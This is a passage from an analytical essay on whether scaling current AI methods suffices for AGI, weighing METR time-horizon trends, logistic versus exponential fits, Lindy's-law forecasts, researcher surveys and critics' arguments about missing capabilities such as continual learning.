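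The conclusion doesn't follow from the curve. Going from 90% to 95% halves the mistakes, which is a large improvement by most standards. Shukla anchored the sigmoid on only two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and took the exponent from Hoffmann's scaling law, so the data did little to determine where the curve levels off. If 90% stood for AGI, the curve would imply that scale is enough, at a budget developers have already spent.

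Where the curve bends depends mainly on how hard the questions are. GPT-4.5 was near the top of the MMLU-Pro curve, but GPT-5.5, released more than a year later, was at the very bottom of the ARC-AGI-3 curve.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon has no maximum, which makes it a better measure for this purpose. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had AI models attempt the same tasks and, for each model, fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the time people needed. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which its curve gives a 50% chance of success.

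A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model works, since models usually finish much faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

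The curve of success against task length is logistic, but this has nothing to do with whether progress follows an S-curve. To measure progress, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each record-setting model's horizon against its release date. A straight line fitted the points very well, which means the horizon grew exponentially, with a doubling time of about seven months since 2019.

Later fits give shorter doubling times. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, using METR's results up to April 2026, gives about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. For models from 2024 and 2025, *METR Time Horizons* gives about three and a half months. The choice of fit matters a great deal even if growth stays exponential. Over two years, the horizon grows about 11-fold if it doubles every seven months and more than 100-fold if it doubles every three and a half months.

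METR also considered a logistic curve for progress over time but rejected it. It saw no sign of a slowdown, and without one, small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to publish an estimate, but it isn't evidence that the ceiling is far away. The same history is compatible with a near or a distant ceiling, as in the example of 100 and 1,000 hours.

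*How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's method favours a straight line. Once METR assumes a logistic relation between task length and success, a new model that solves one more task will almost certainly continue the trend, and METR tends to add models that it expects to set records. This may be partly right, since a smooth trend can depend on very few long tasks. But the line would still flatten if new models stopped solving longer tasks, because the method can't create successes.

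### An inflection point in June 2025?

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani challenged METR's reading in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 state-of-the-art models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Their curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had fitted the same kind of curve to a shorter series and found an inflection point far in the future.

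A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of about two hours, so the fit implies a ceiling of roughly four hours.

The result depends heavily on how one measures error. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally whether a model's horizon is five minutes or two hours. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in time itself. If the curve gives 10 minutes for a model whose horizon is 5, that adds 25 to the total. If it gives 150 minutes for a model whose horizon is 137, that adds 169, although the first estimate is 100% too high and the second only 9%. The fit therefore depends mostly on the eight models released from September 2024 onwards, and hardly at all on older models with horizons of seconds or minutes. Over such a short period, steady exponential growth and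 the nearly straight middle of a logistic curve are hard to tell apart.

Measured this way, the mean squared error was 27 for the logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential. The horizons were probably in minutes, given the size of these figures, so the typical errors would be about 5 and 18 minutes. But the comparison is biased towards the logistic curve, because Ge and colleagues chose its three parameters to minimise this error, while METR chose the exponential's two to minimise a different one. Both figures are also in-sample, meaning they measure how well each curve fits the points used to draw it, not how well it predicts new ones.

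### Multiplying base ability by reasoning

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies a base ability, which comes from pre-training and other training without reasoning, by a reasoning factor that applies only to reasoning models. Each follows its own logistic curve. In their fit, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024, shortly after the turn to reasoning models began, and reasoning reaches its own on 6 June 2026. In this account, gains from larger models and more data were already levelling off, and reasoning kept the overall trend going. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

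They support this with a theorem about multiplying several logistic curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point, keeps growing until the last one, and then levels off. This happens because the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. If three components each grow at a rate of 10% a month, the product grows at 30%. Its rate falls to about 20% when the first component levels off, then to 10%, and finally to almost zero. A forecaster who extrapolates the product's growth is therefore assuming that new components will appear, as in the chains of S-curves in other technologies.

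The theorem doesn't match METR's data very well, though. In the theorem, growth slows every time a component levels off, whereas METR's trend sped up around 2024. The theorem also assumes that all the components are present from the start, but developers added reasoning training late. The fitted model handles this with a switch, absent from the theorem, that turns reasoning on.

Even if the two-part model were right, it wouldn't show that data and compute alone had reached their limit by the end of 2024, because its horizontal axis is time. Ge and colleagues attribute the levelling off of base ability to the prohibitive cost of scaling, so the fit doesn't show what more data and compute would have achieved. Most of the later models in the data are also reasoning models, so the fit has few direct observations of base ability after September 2024.

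Ge and colleagues acknowledge several of these weaknesses. They say that they used more parameters than METR, that the errors aren't fairly comparable, that nobody has validated multiplying base ability by reasoning, and that two components leave out a great deal. They present a plateau as a plausible alternative and accept that exponential growth may continue. In their abstract they are less cautious, and claim that the data don't support exponential growth even over shorter periods.

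### What the next models did

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives the model's time horizon as about 12 hours, three times the ceiling that the single logistic curve implies.

Part of the gap arises because METR had switched in January from a suite of 170 tasks to one of 228. According to its announcement, *Time Horizon 1.1*, the new suite raised GPT-5's horizon from 137 minutes to 214. Scaling the implied ceiling by the same proportion would raise it from about four hours to a little over six. Opus 4.6 still reaches about twice that level, so the single logistic curve failed its first test on new data.

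METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, also predicted poorly. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025, it gives about six and a half hours for February 2026. A doubling every four months gives about ten, which is much closer. The original trend's prediction was therefore too low, the opposite of the error Ge and colleagues had warned about.

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". It also posted a notice that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The two-part model is therefore hard to judge, because it predicted a slowdown from mid-2026, just when the best AI systems passed that limit. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply between July and September, which doesn't look like a plateau. But because that test has a maximum score, neither a steep rise in the middle of its range nor a flat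 line near the top is a good guide to overall progress.

METR published a new version of its chart in November 2026, in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement than on programming. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

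The shape of the trend may therefore depend on the kind of work. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and that real work is messier. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, where the length of task that its models could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is a serious objection to treating METR's hours as hours of ordinary work. But four months of data from one company can't establish a long-term growth rate, let alone an inflection point.

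The shape of the curve also depends on which models are included. One example is METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed (interval about 1.3 to 3 times). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change in speed. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes the same period look like an acceleration. Outsiders who fit curves to public releases may therefore be missing the most recent part of the trend.

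### Converting ability into hours

The vertical axis of METR's chart also relies on a questionable assumption, that each doubling of the time people need for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (October 2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and letting difficulty follow a flexible curve instead of a straight line.

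Task difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. To check their curve, Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. Their method scored better than METR's on all 12 measures, mainly because it gave better estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual models, the difference was within the margin of error.

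They don't dispute the exponential growth. Neither method uses release dates to estimate a horizon, so neither assumes a straight line over time. This partly answers the complaint that METR's method produces its own trend.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability on a scale without units of time, as an exam board might rate students who had answered questions of varying difficulty. After rescaling, these abilities almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons. An exponential trend in hours is therefore nearly the same as a straight-line trend in ability. Converting one into the other depends on how the length of a task relates to its difficulty, and the tasks in this data reach only about 30 hours.

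Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same relation. If difficulty rises more steeply beyond 30 hours, the time horizon will seem to approach a plateau while ability improves as fast as before. If there is another flat stretch, the horizon will rise sharply even though ability isn't improving any faster. The tasks, rather than the models, could therefore cause a future bend in METR's chart or prevent one from appearing.

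### Plateau forecasts that came too early

Scott Alexander replied to Ge and colleagues in May 2026, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that no exponential trend can last forever but objects to assuming that it will end at the moment someone analyses it. The United Nations, for example, has repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they then kept falling. The International Energy Agency likewise expected solar power's growth to level off in successive editions of its annual World Energy Outlook, but it continued. Alexander puts Ge and colleagues' curve first on his list of such mistakes.

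That ranking is a little unfair, because Ge and colleagues explicitly declined to offer a rigorous forecast. Alexander also picked his cases because they failed, and he doesn't count the plateau forecasts that came true or the exponential forecasts that went wrong. In Sood and colleagues' test of 25 technologies, assuming no change gave smaller errors over five years than extrapolating exponential growth from past performance. Alexander's examples do show that a trend's surprisingly long run is a poor reason to expect it to stop.

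For someone who knows nothing about the process behind a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a thing will probably last about as long again as it already has. Suppose a trend has lasted T years, and we are looking at it from a random moment in its lifetime. It will end within the next t years if at least T/(T + t) of its lifetime has already passed. Since every fraction is equally likely, the chance of this is

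t/(T + t)

Alexander dates the scaling era from 2019, so T is seven years. The formula then gives a 2/9, or 22%, chance that the trend ends within two years and a 50% chance that it ends within seven. He says the trend can be expected to last another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median under this formula. The mean is infinite because the formula gives extremely long lifetimes a considerable probability.

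The result depends on when the trend began:

| Start of the trend | Years by 2026 | Chance of ending within 2 years | Chance of ending within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 | 13% | 42% |
| GPT-1, which Alexander dates to 2017 | 9 | 18% | 53% |
| Alexander's scaling era, 2019 | 7 | 22% | 59% |
| The faster progress since 2024 | 2 | 50% | 83% |

Alexander calls the choice of 2019 somewhat arbitrary. It is also hard to defend under his own rule, which counts from the last time the trend changed shape. Both METR's horizons and Epoch AI's index sped up around 2024, which would make T about two years and the chance of another change by 2028 about 50%. Lindy's law doesn't predict the direction of that change, which could be a further acceleration, so the 50% isn't the probability that progress will slow down.

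The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful. People started writing about AI trends because progress had become spectacular and expensive. A trend might attract the most attention either shortly before its funding runs out or shortly before it speeds up, and we can't use the formula to determine which.

Alexander prefers to use knowledge of the process where it exists. He reports that forecasters who model data centres and spending think developers can keep scaling at the current rate for another few years. He asks anyone who predicts an earlier plateau either to present such a model or to explain why they don't start from Lindy's law. This demand is reasonable, but it applies equally to anyone who confidently extrapolates the exponential for longer than Lindy's law implies.

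The law has a more basic limitation when applied to scale alone. The seven years since 2019 include every new method that developers introduced, so they are a track record for the whole field. A recipe frozen in 2026 would have almost no track record, so T would be close to zero. The formula would then make it nearly certain that progress with that recipe will end within two years, but only because the recipe has been observed for so little time.

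## Expert judgement: surveys, positions and the wait for a new method

Fitted curves can't show the limits of current methods, so many people rely on the judgement of those who work with these methods. Surveys suggest that most researchers doubt that scale alone is enough for AGI, while the heads of the largest AI companies sound more confident that it is near. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers were judging current methods and the company heads were judging an industry that keeps inventing new ones.

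### The AAAI survey

The most widely quoted figure comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Between summer 2024 and spring 2025, its president Francesca Rossi and 24 experienced researchers wrote a study of 17 topics in AI, and the association surveyed its wider community on the same topics. The survey received 475 responses (AAAI, 2025). About 20% of respondents were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America.

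In the survey, 76% of respondents considered "scaling up current AI approaches" "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, as quoted in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). Fortune (2025) took this as a sign that most academics in the field agree with LeCun.

That may be true, but the survey is weaker evidence for it than it appears, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning, and only 31% answered those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body, such as a robot). If the questions on AGI drew as few people as embodied AI did, the 76% would be about 112 people, less than a quarter of all respondents. Even then, the random error would be only about 7 percentage points either way, so the people who answered were clearly sceptical, but we can't tell whether those who skipped the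 topic agreed with them.

The respondents may also have favoured other approaches. AAAI covers all of AI, including symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit facts and rules. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. Since then, language models have improved greatly at reasoning, mostly through reinforcement learning. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI generated in a single batch in 2026, many with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean is symbolic, so the respondents weren't entirely wrong, but a language model that writes proofs for a checker is still mostly a neural network.

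The phrase "current AI approaches" is also ambiguous. In early 2025 it could have meant pure text predictors, reasoning models like o1, or machine learning in general. Someone who thought AGI needed a better kind of memory could have answered "unlikely" even if they expected a company to add that memory within two years. "Unlikely" might mean a 40% chance to one person and 2% to another. The survey also came out before o3, GPT-5 and all the models of 2026, which may have changed people's minds.

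### Newer surveys and panels

No later survey seems to have repeated the question. O’Donovan and colleagues published a much larger survey in March 2026, but they collected its 4,260 responses in June and July 2024, before the first reasoning models, and asked mainly about risks, benefits and responsibilities. Even that survey's respondents were self-selected, since about 4% of the researchers invited ended up in the final data.

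O'Donovan and colleagues criticise surveys that ask researchers for predictions, because these treat researchers as having special access to the future and hide their uncertainty. In a 2023 survey, for example, two milestones that sound nearly equivalent, machines outperforming humans at every task and the full automation of labour, had median dates 69 years apart. A differently worded question about scaling might have produced a very different figure from 76%. Forecasts of dates are also poor evidence about whether scale alone is enough, since someone who expects AGI in 2047 may expect several new methods before then.

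A more recent judgement comes from the international committee that reports every five years for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). According to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), the committee credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021 and concludes that scaling is "running into data and compute constraints", which is moving the frontier towards reasoning and test-time compute.

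The *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes scaling as "hitting limits", but these are shortages of data and compute, not a ceiling on the method itself. The committee doesn't seem to expect a plateau, because it thinks the next five years will be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues.

### The case that present methods are enough

In their review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues describe a camp that thinks AGI requires no fundamentally new paradigm, only the current one at sufficient scale, "with incremental architectural improvements along the way". Even this camp therefore expects methods to keep changing, and few people seem to claim that entirely unchanged methods would reach AGI.

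The camp's best argument is the track record of falling prediction error and lengthening time horizons. Developers achieved this without having a theory of intelligence or first solving memory, common sense or planning as separate problems. On this view, the remaining weaknesses are differences of degree, and anyone who claims one is a difference in kind has to explain why it won't shrink like the others. Transformer's article on researchers who want to replace language models accepts much of this, finding little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon and acknowledging that language models might reach AGI before any alternative is ready.

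Company leaders have made similar predictions but usually leave open how much new invention they assume. In early 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AGI could come as early as 2026. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said it could arrive in four years or sooner. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) attributes this forecast to his growing confidence that the industry has found the right technical approach. Someone can be confident in the approach and still think some important parts of it are missing.

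Many of these people have a financial interest in the answer. Fortune points out that predictions of imminent AGI help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware and energy. LeCun's company will be worth more if language models fall short. O'Donovan and colleagues recommend scepticism towards anyone with such a stake. They also cite research on other technologies, which found that the people closest to a technology tend to be more uncertain about it than those one step removed. People with a financial interest can still be right, so their reasons deserve more attention than their confidence.

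### Why critics expect a missing piece

LeCun mainly objects to what current models learn to predict. A language model predicts individual tokens, and a comparable model of video would predict individual pixels, although most of that detail is irrelevant to what happens next. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses its input into an abstract description and predicts only the description of what follows. If someone pushes a glass off a table, such a system should predict that the glass will fall and probably break, without predicting the reflections on every shard.

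LeCun wants to combine this with a system that acts and learns from the consequences. It would use its model of the world to simulate several possible actions, compare the results, and carry out the best one. That should take far less trial and error than learning every consequence in practice. According to Transformer, a robot using V-JEPA 2, a version Meta built, could follow commands to move objects it had never seen before. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend this kind of planning beyond the physical world, for instance to planning a product launch. So far such planning works only for fairly short and specific tasks, so the argument against language models is stronger than the evidence for this replacement.

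The AAAI study's chapter on embodied AI, which the computer scientist Alan Mackworth chaired, gives a related reason to doubt that text is enough. People seldom write down the everyday knowledge they assume everyone shares. A system that only reads or watches also has trouble learning what causes what. If a light goes on whenever someone enters a room, an observer can't tell whether a switch or a motion sensor turns it on, but someone who walks in without touching the switch will find out.

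This objection applies more to how GPT-3 was trained than to how models are trained in 2026. Reinforcement learning lets a model act, for instance by running a program and seeing whether it fails, so modern models no longer learn only by observing. Mackworth also accepts that a body isn't strictly necessary for learning about causes, so the chapter supports training models through interaction more than it supports giving every AI system a robot body. A lack of physical skill would also matter little if AGI is defined only by cognitive tasks.

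Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who worked on AlexNet, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks the field has now returned to research, "just with big computers", because the present scale is already so large. Multiplying a small training run by a hundred is easy, but a company that already spends billions can't keep making its runs a hundred times larger. Someone could accept this and still believe that a model a hundred times larger would be much better, so it is a stronger argument about how to spend the next billion dollars than about what scale could eventually achieve.

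Chollet, who designed the original ARC-AGI test, objects to treating skill as intelligence because he defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) estimates that leading models almost matched people on the first version of the test, but used 20 to 40 times as much cognitive effort. It concludes that neither scaling nor new mechanisms will be enough on its own, and that the best systems combine learned knowledge with efficient search.

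According to Sarma and colleagues, supporters and critics of scaling both expect benchmark scores to keep rising but disagree about whether those gains carry over to genuinely new tasks. That is a question about how models learn, and experiments can at least partly answer it.

### Google DeepMind on evolutions and paradigm shifts

Genewein and colleagues, who include Shane Legg, claim "relatively broad consensus" that the current recipe, even with reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools, is insufficient for human-level AGI. They cite no survey, but the claim fits the AAAI result, and they make it despite working for a company with strong reasons to defend the recipe.

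They say current systems still lack almost unlimited context, working memory, the ability to keep learning, and robust decisions in interactive environments. They call such additions "evolutions" of the current paradigm, because large research communities are already working on them with the biggest models. They reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as an entirely new architecture or training procedure. They think AGI will require some evolutions, but don't say that it will require a paradigm shift.

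This distinction explains how Hassabis can expect AGI within four years while his researchers consider current methods inadequate. It also means the AAAI respondents could be right about current approaches and still be surprised by how soon AGI arrives. Scale alone isn't enough if continual learning counts as a new method, but the believers in scaling described by Sarma and colleagues could claim to have been right if it counts as a normal improvement to the existing one.

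Genewein and colleagues think developers can probably increase effective compute by a few more orders of magnitude, though parts of the scaling paradigm seem to be approaching their limits. They reject a simple reading of Sutton's bitter lesson. If intelligence is a kind of search, more compute allows more search, but brute-force search fails in almost every realistic problem, even chess. The large gains come from searching more efficiently, for instance by learning which moves are worth considering.

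They are more optimistic about scaling once human-level AGI exists. A company could then run millions of copies, each working far faster than a person, and they find it hard to argue that this wouldn't amount to superintelligence. Running many copies of today's models is less promising, because every copy would lack the same abilities. The report therefore offers some support for the view that scaling would help after AGI, but not for the claim that scaling current methods will produce AGI.

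### Learning from few examples and after deployment

The most specific objection to current models is that they don't learn as people do, from little experience and throughout their lives. Transformer's article compares a teenager in Florida, who needs 50 hours of supervised driving before getting a licence, with Waymo's self-driving system, which has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the teenager would cover 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has driven over 130,000 times as far on real roads.

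The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the teenager has already spent up to about 90,000 waking hours learning how objects move and how people behave, and Waymo's mileage keeps growing long after the system has learned to drive. But even if we count all those waking hours as driving, they come to only 2.7 million miles, about a seventy-fifth of Waymo's total, so there is still a gap, though its exact size is unknown.

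A language model can learn a task from a few examples in its input, without changing its parameters. This ability improved a great deal in 2026. The best score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 under the standard set-up rose from below 1% to over 60% within a few months. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* had described a sharp drop in performance on this version of the benchmark only half a year earlier. Models can evidently work out unfamiliar rules quickly, at least in games with fixed rules and clear goals.

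Keeping what they learn is harder for models, because one with frozen parameters loses what it worked out in a session unless other software saves it. One remedy is to keep the whole history in the model's input, but standard attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. An assistant that accumulates 50,000 tokens of experience every working day would have 10 million after 200 days, and processing them all would take 40,000 times as many comparisons as processing one day's. Genewein and colleagues mention newer architectures, such as Mamba, whose computation grows only in proportion to length. Processing the 200 days would then take 200 times as much computation as processing one, but replacing attention would be a change of method.

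Software can also store the history elsewhere and retrieve only the parts that seem relevant. This works well for facts, such as a customer's address. Whether it works for skills is less clear, because someone who has practised the violin for a year can do things that someone with a year of excellent notes cannot.

Alternatively, developers could keep training the model. New training can overwrite old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A company could reduce this by retraining the model every month on its old data and everything it had encountered since. That would take only more data and compute, so scale alone could in principle produce a system that learns after deployment. But a correction from one user might be a few hundred tokens among trillions, and a model usually needs many examples before such training reliably changes its behaviour. To learn continuously this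 way, a model would therefore have to learn from a few examples by changing its parameters, and good performance in a game session doesn't show that it can.

Work in 2026 seems to have done more to improve how AI systems learn within a task than how they retain what they learned. A version of Genewein and colleagues' report that cites results from autumn 2026 still lists continual learning among the missing ingredients.

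### How long a new method might take

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander disputes the common view that AGI must be far away if present methods can't reach it. He compares AI methods to an evolutionary tree. The common ancestor of language models and AGI is probably not very far back, because even most critics want to keep much of the existing technology. LeCun, for example, would replace language models but keep deep learning, while Marcus would combine deep learning with something else.

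Alexander then uses Lindy's law to estimate how long the next advance will take, with T now standing for the years since the last advance of a similar size. The chance of another, t/(T + t), reaches 25% when t is a third of T. The transformer is nine years old, so there is a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three years. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it takes a little over five years to reach the same chance. Applying the formula to the other dated milestones on his list gives a much wider range:

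| Last advance of the required size | Years by 2026 | 25% chance within | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 8% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5.3 years | 24% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 36% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 1.3 years | 56% |
| Long reasoning and test-time compute, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 71% |

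The estimate depends almost entirely on how large the missing advance is, and the experts disagree about that. If continual learning is about as hard as the step to reasoning models, it could come very soon. If AGI needs something as fundamental as multi-layer networks, the formula gives only a small chance within five years.

Alexander also chose his milestones with hindsight. We know the transformer was important from what developers did with it over the following years. A similarly important method may already exist unrecognised, which would shorten the wait. On the other hand, people tend to remember recent advances in more detail, which makes them look frequent. Four of his six milestones date from 2010 or later, and someone writing in 2050 might merge the last three into one.

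The calculation also assumes that the next large advance will supply the ability missing for AGI, but it may not. If there is an even chance that it does, the probability of gaining that ability within three years falls from 25% to 12.5%. If AGI needs two such advances, the probability of reaching it in that time falls further.

Even without these problems, Lindy's law allows for long delays. Suppose AGI would arrive in five years if present methods were enough, but it actually needs one advance as large as the transformer, followed by two years of development. There is a 25% chance that the advance comes within three years and causes no delay, and a 41% chance that it takes more than 13 years, which would delay AGI by over a decade. Alexander is right that the need for a new method is no reason to dismiss AGI in the near future, but his own formula also gives a substantial chance of a long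 delay.

He expects a shorter wait than the formula implies, because AI has far more researchers than it used to and AI systems will increasingly help them. New ideas may get harder to find as a field matures, but he thinks growth in the number of researchers usually cancels this out. The balance could differ in AI. Genewein and colleagues call it nearly impossible to predict true paradigm shifts or their effects.

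### Would a new method start from today's compute?

Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that they wouldn't need to repeat this work for a new method because the data centres already exist. If researchers found one in 2030, a company willing to take the risk could quickly use it to train a very large model. He therefore expects that if language models stop improving, companies will spend a few months trying proposals they already have, and progress will then resume where it stopped.

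In Foster's model of technological change, by contrast, a successor usually starts well below the technology it replaces. Alexander would reply that compute carries over from one method to the next, unlike, say, a propeller factory's equipment when the industry moves to jet engines. This is plausible for some of the alternatives. JEPA is a neural network and can run on existing chips. So can models pre-trained with reinforcement learning, which Genewein and colleagues mention as a possible paradigm shift. Others on their list would need different hardware, such as analogue computers or neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's circuits more closely. A company that switched to those would have to wait for manufacturers to design and produce them in large numbers, and its existing data centres would help little.

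A few months also seems too short to choose a method. Most of the modifications that Zhao and colleagues tested did not clearly improve the transformer, and hyper-connections needed a redesign before DeepSeek could use them. A more radical method would probably need at least as much work, though companies now have far more compute for such tests than in 2017.

Alexander expects companies to avoid risky alternatives as long as scaling works, which would leave most work on them until after a plateau. But some companies have already started. Google DeepMind announced in early 2025 that it would build large models that simulate the world, and investors are putting billions into start-ups that pursue other approaches. If one of these approaches succeeds before language models stall, there may be no visible pause between the old method and the new one. Outside observers would then find it even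 harder to tell whether scale alone would have been enough.

Data may carry over to a new method less easily than compute. The transformer could immediately use text that had accumulated on the internet over decades. A method that learns by acting needs records of actions and their consequences, which are much scarcer. Companies can produce such records for software by running many simulated environments at once. But simulators of the physical world may not be realistic enough, and robots can gather experience only as fast as they can move.
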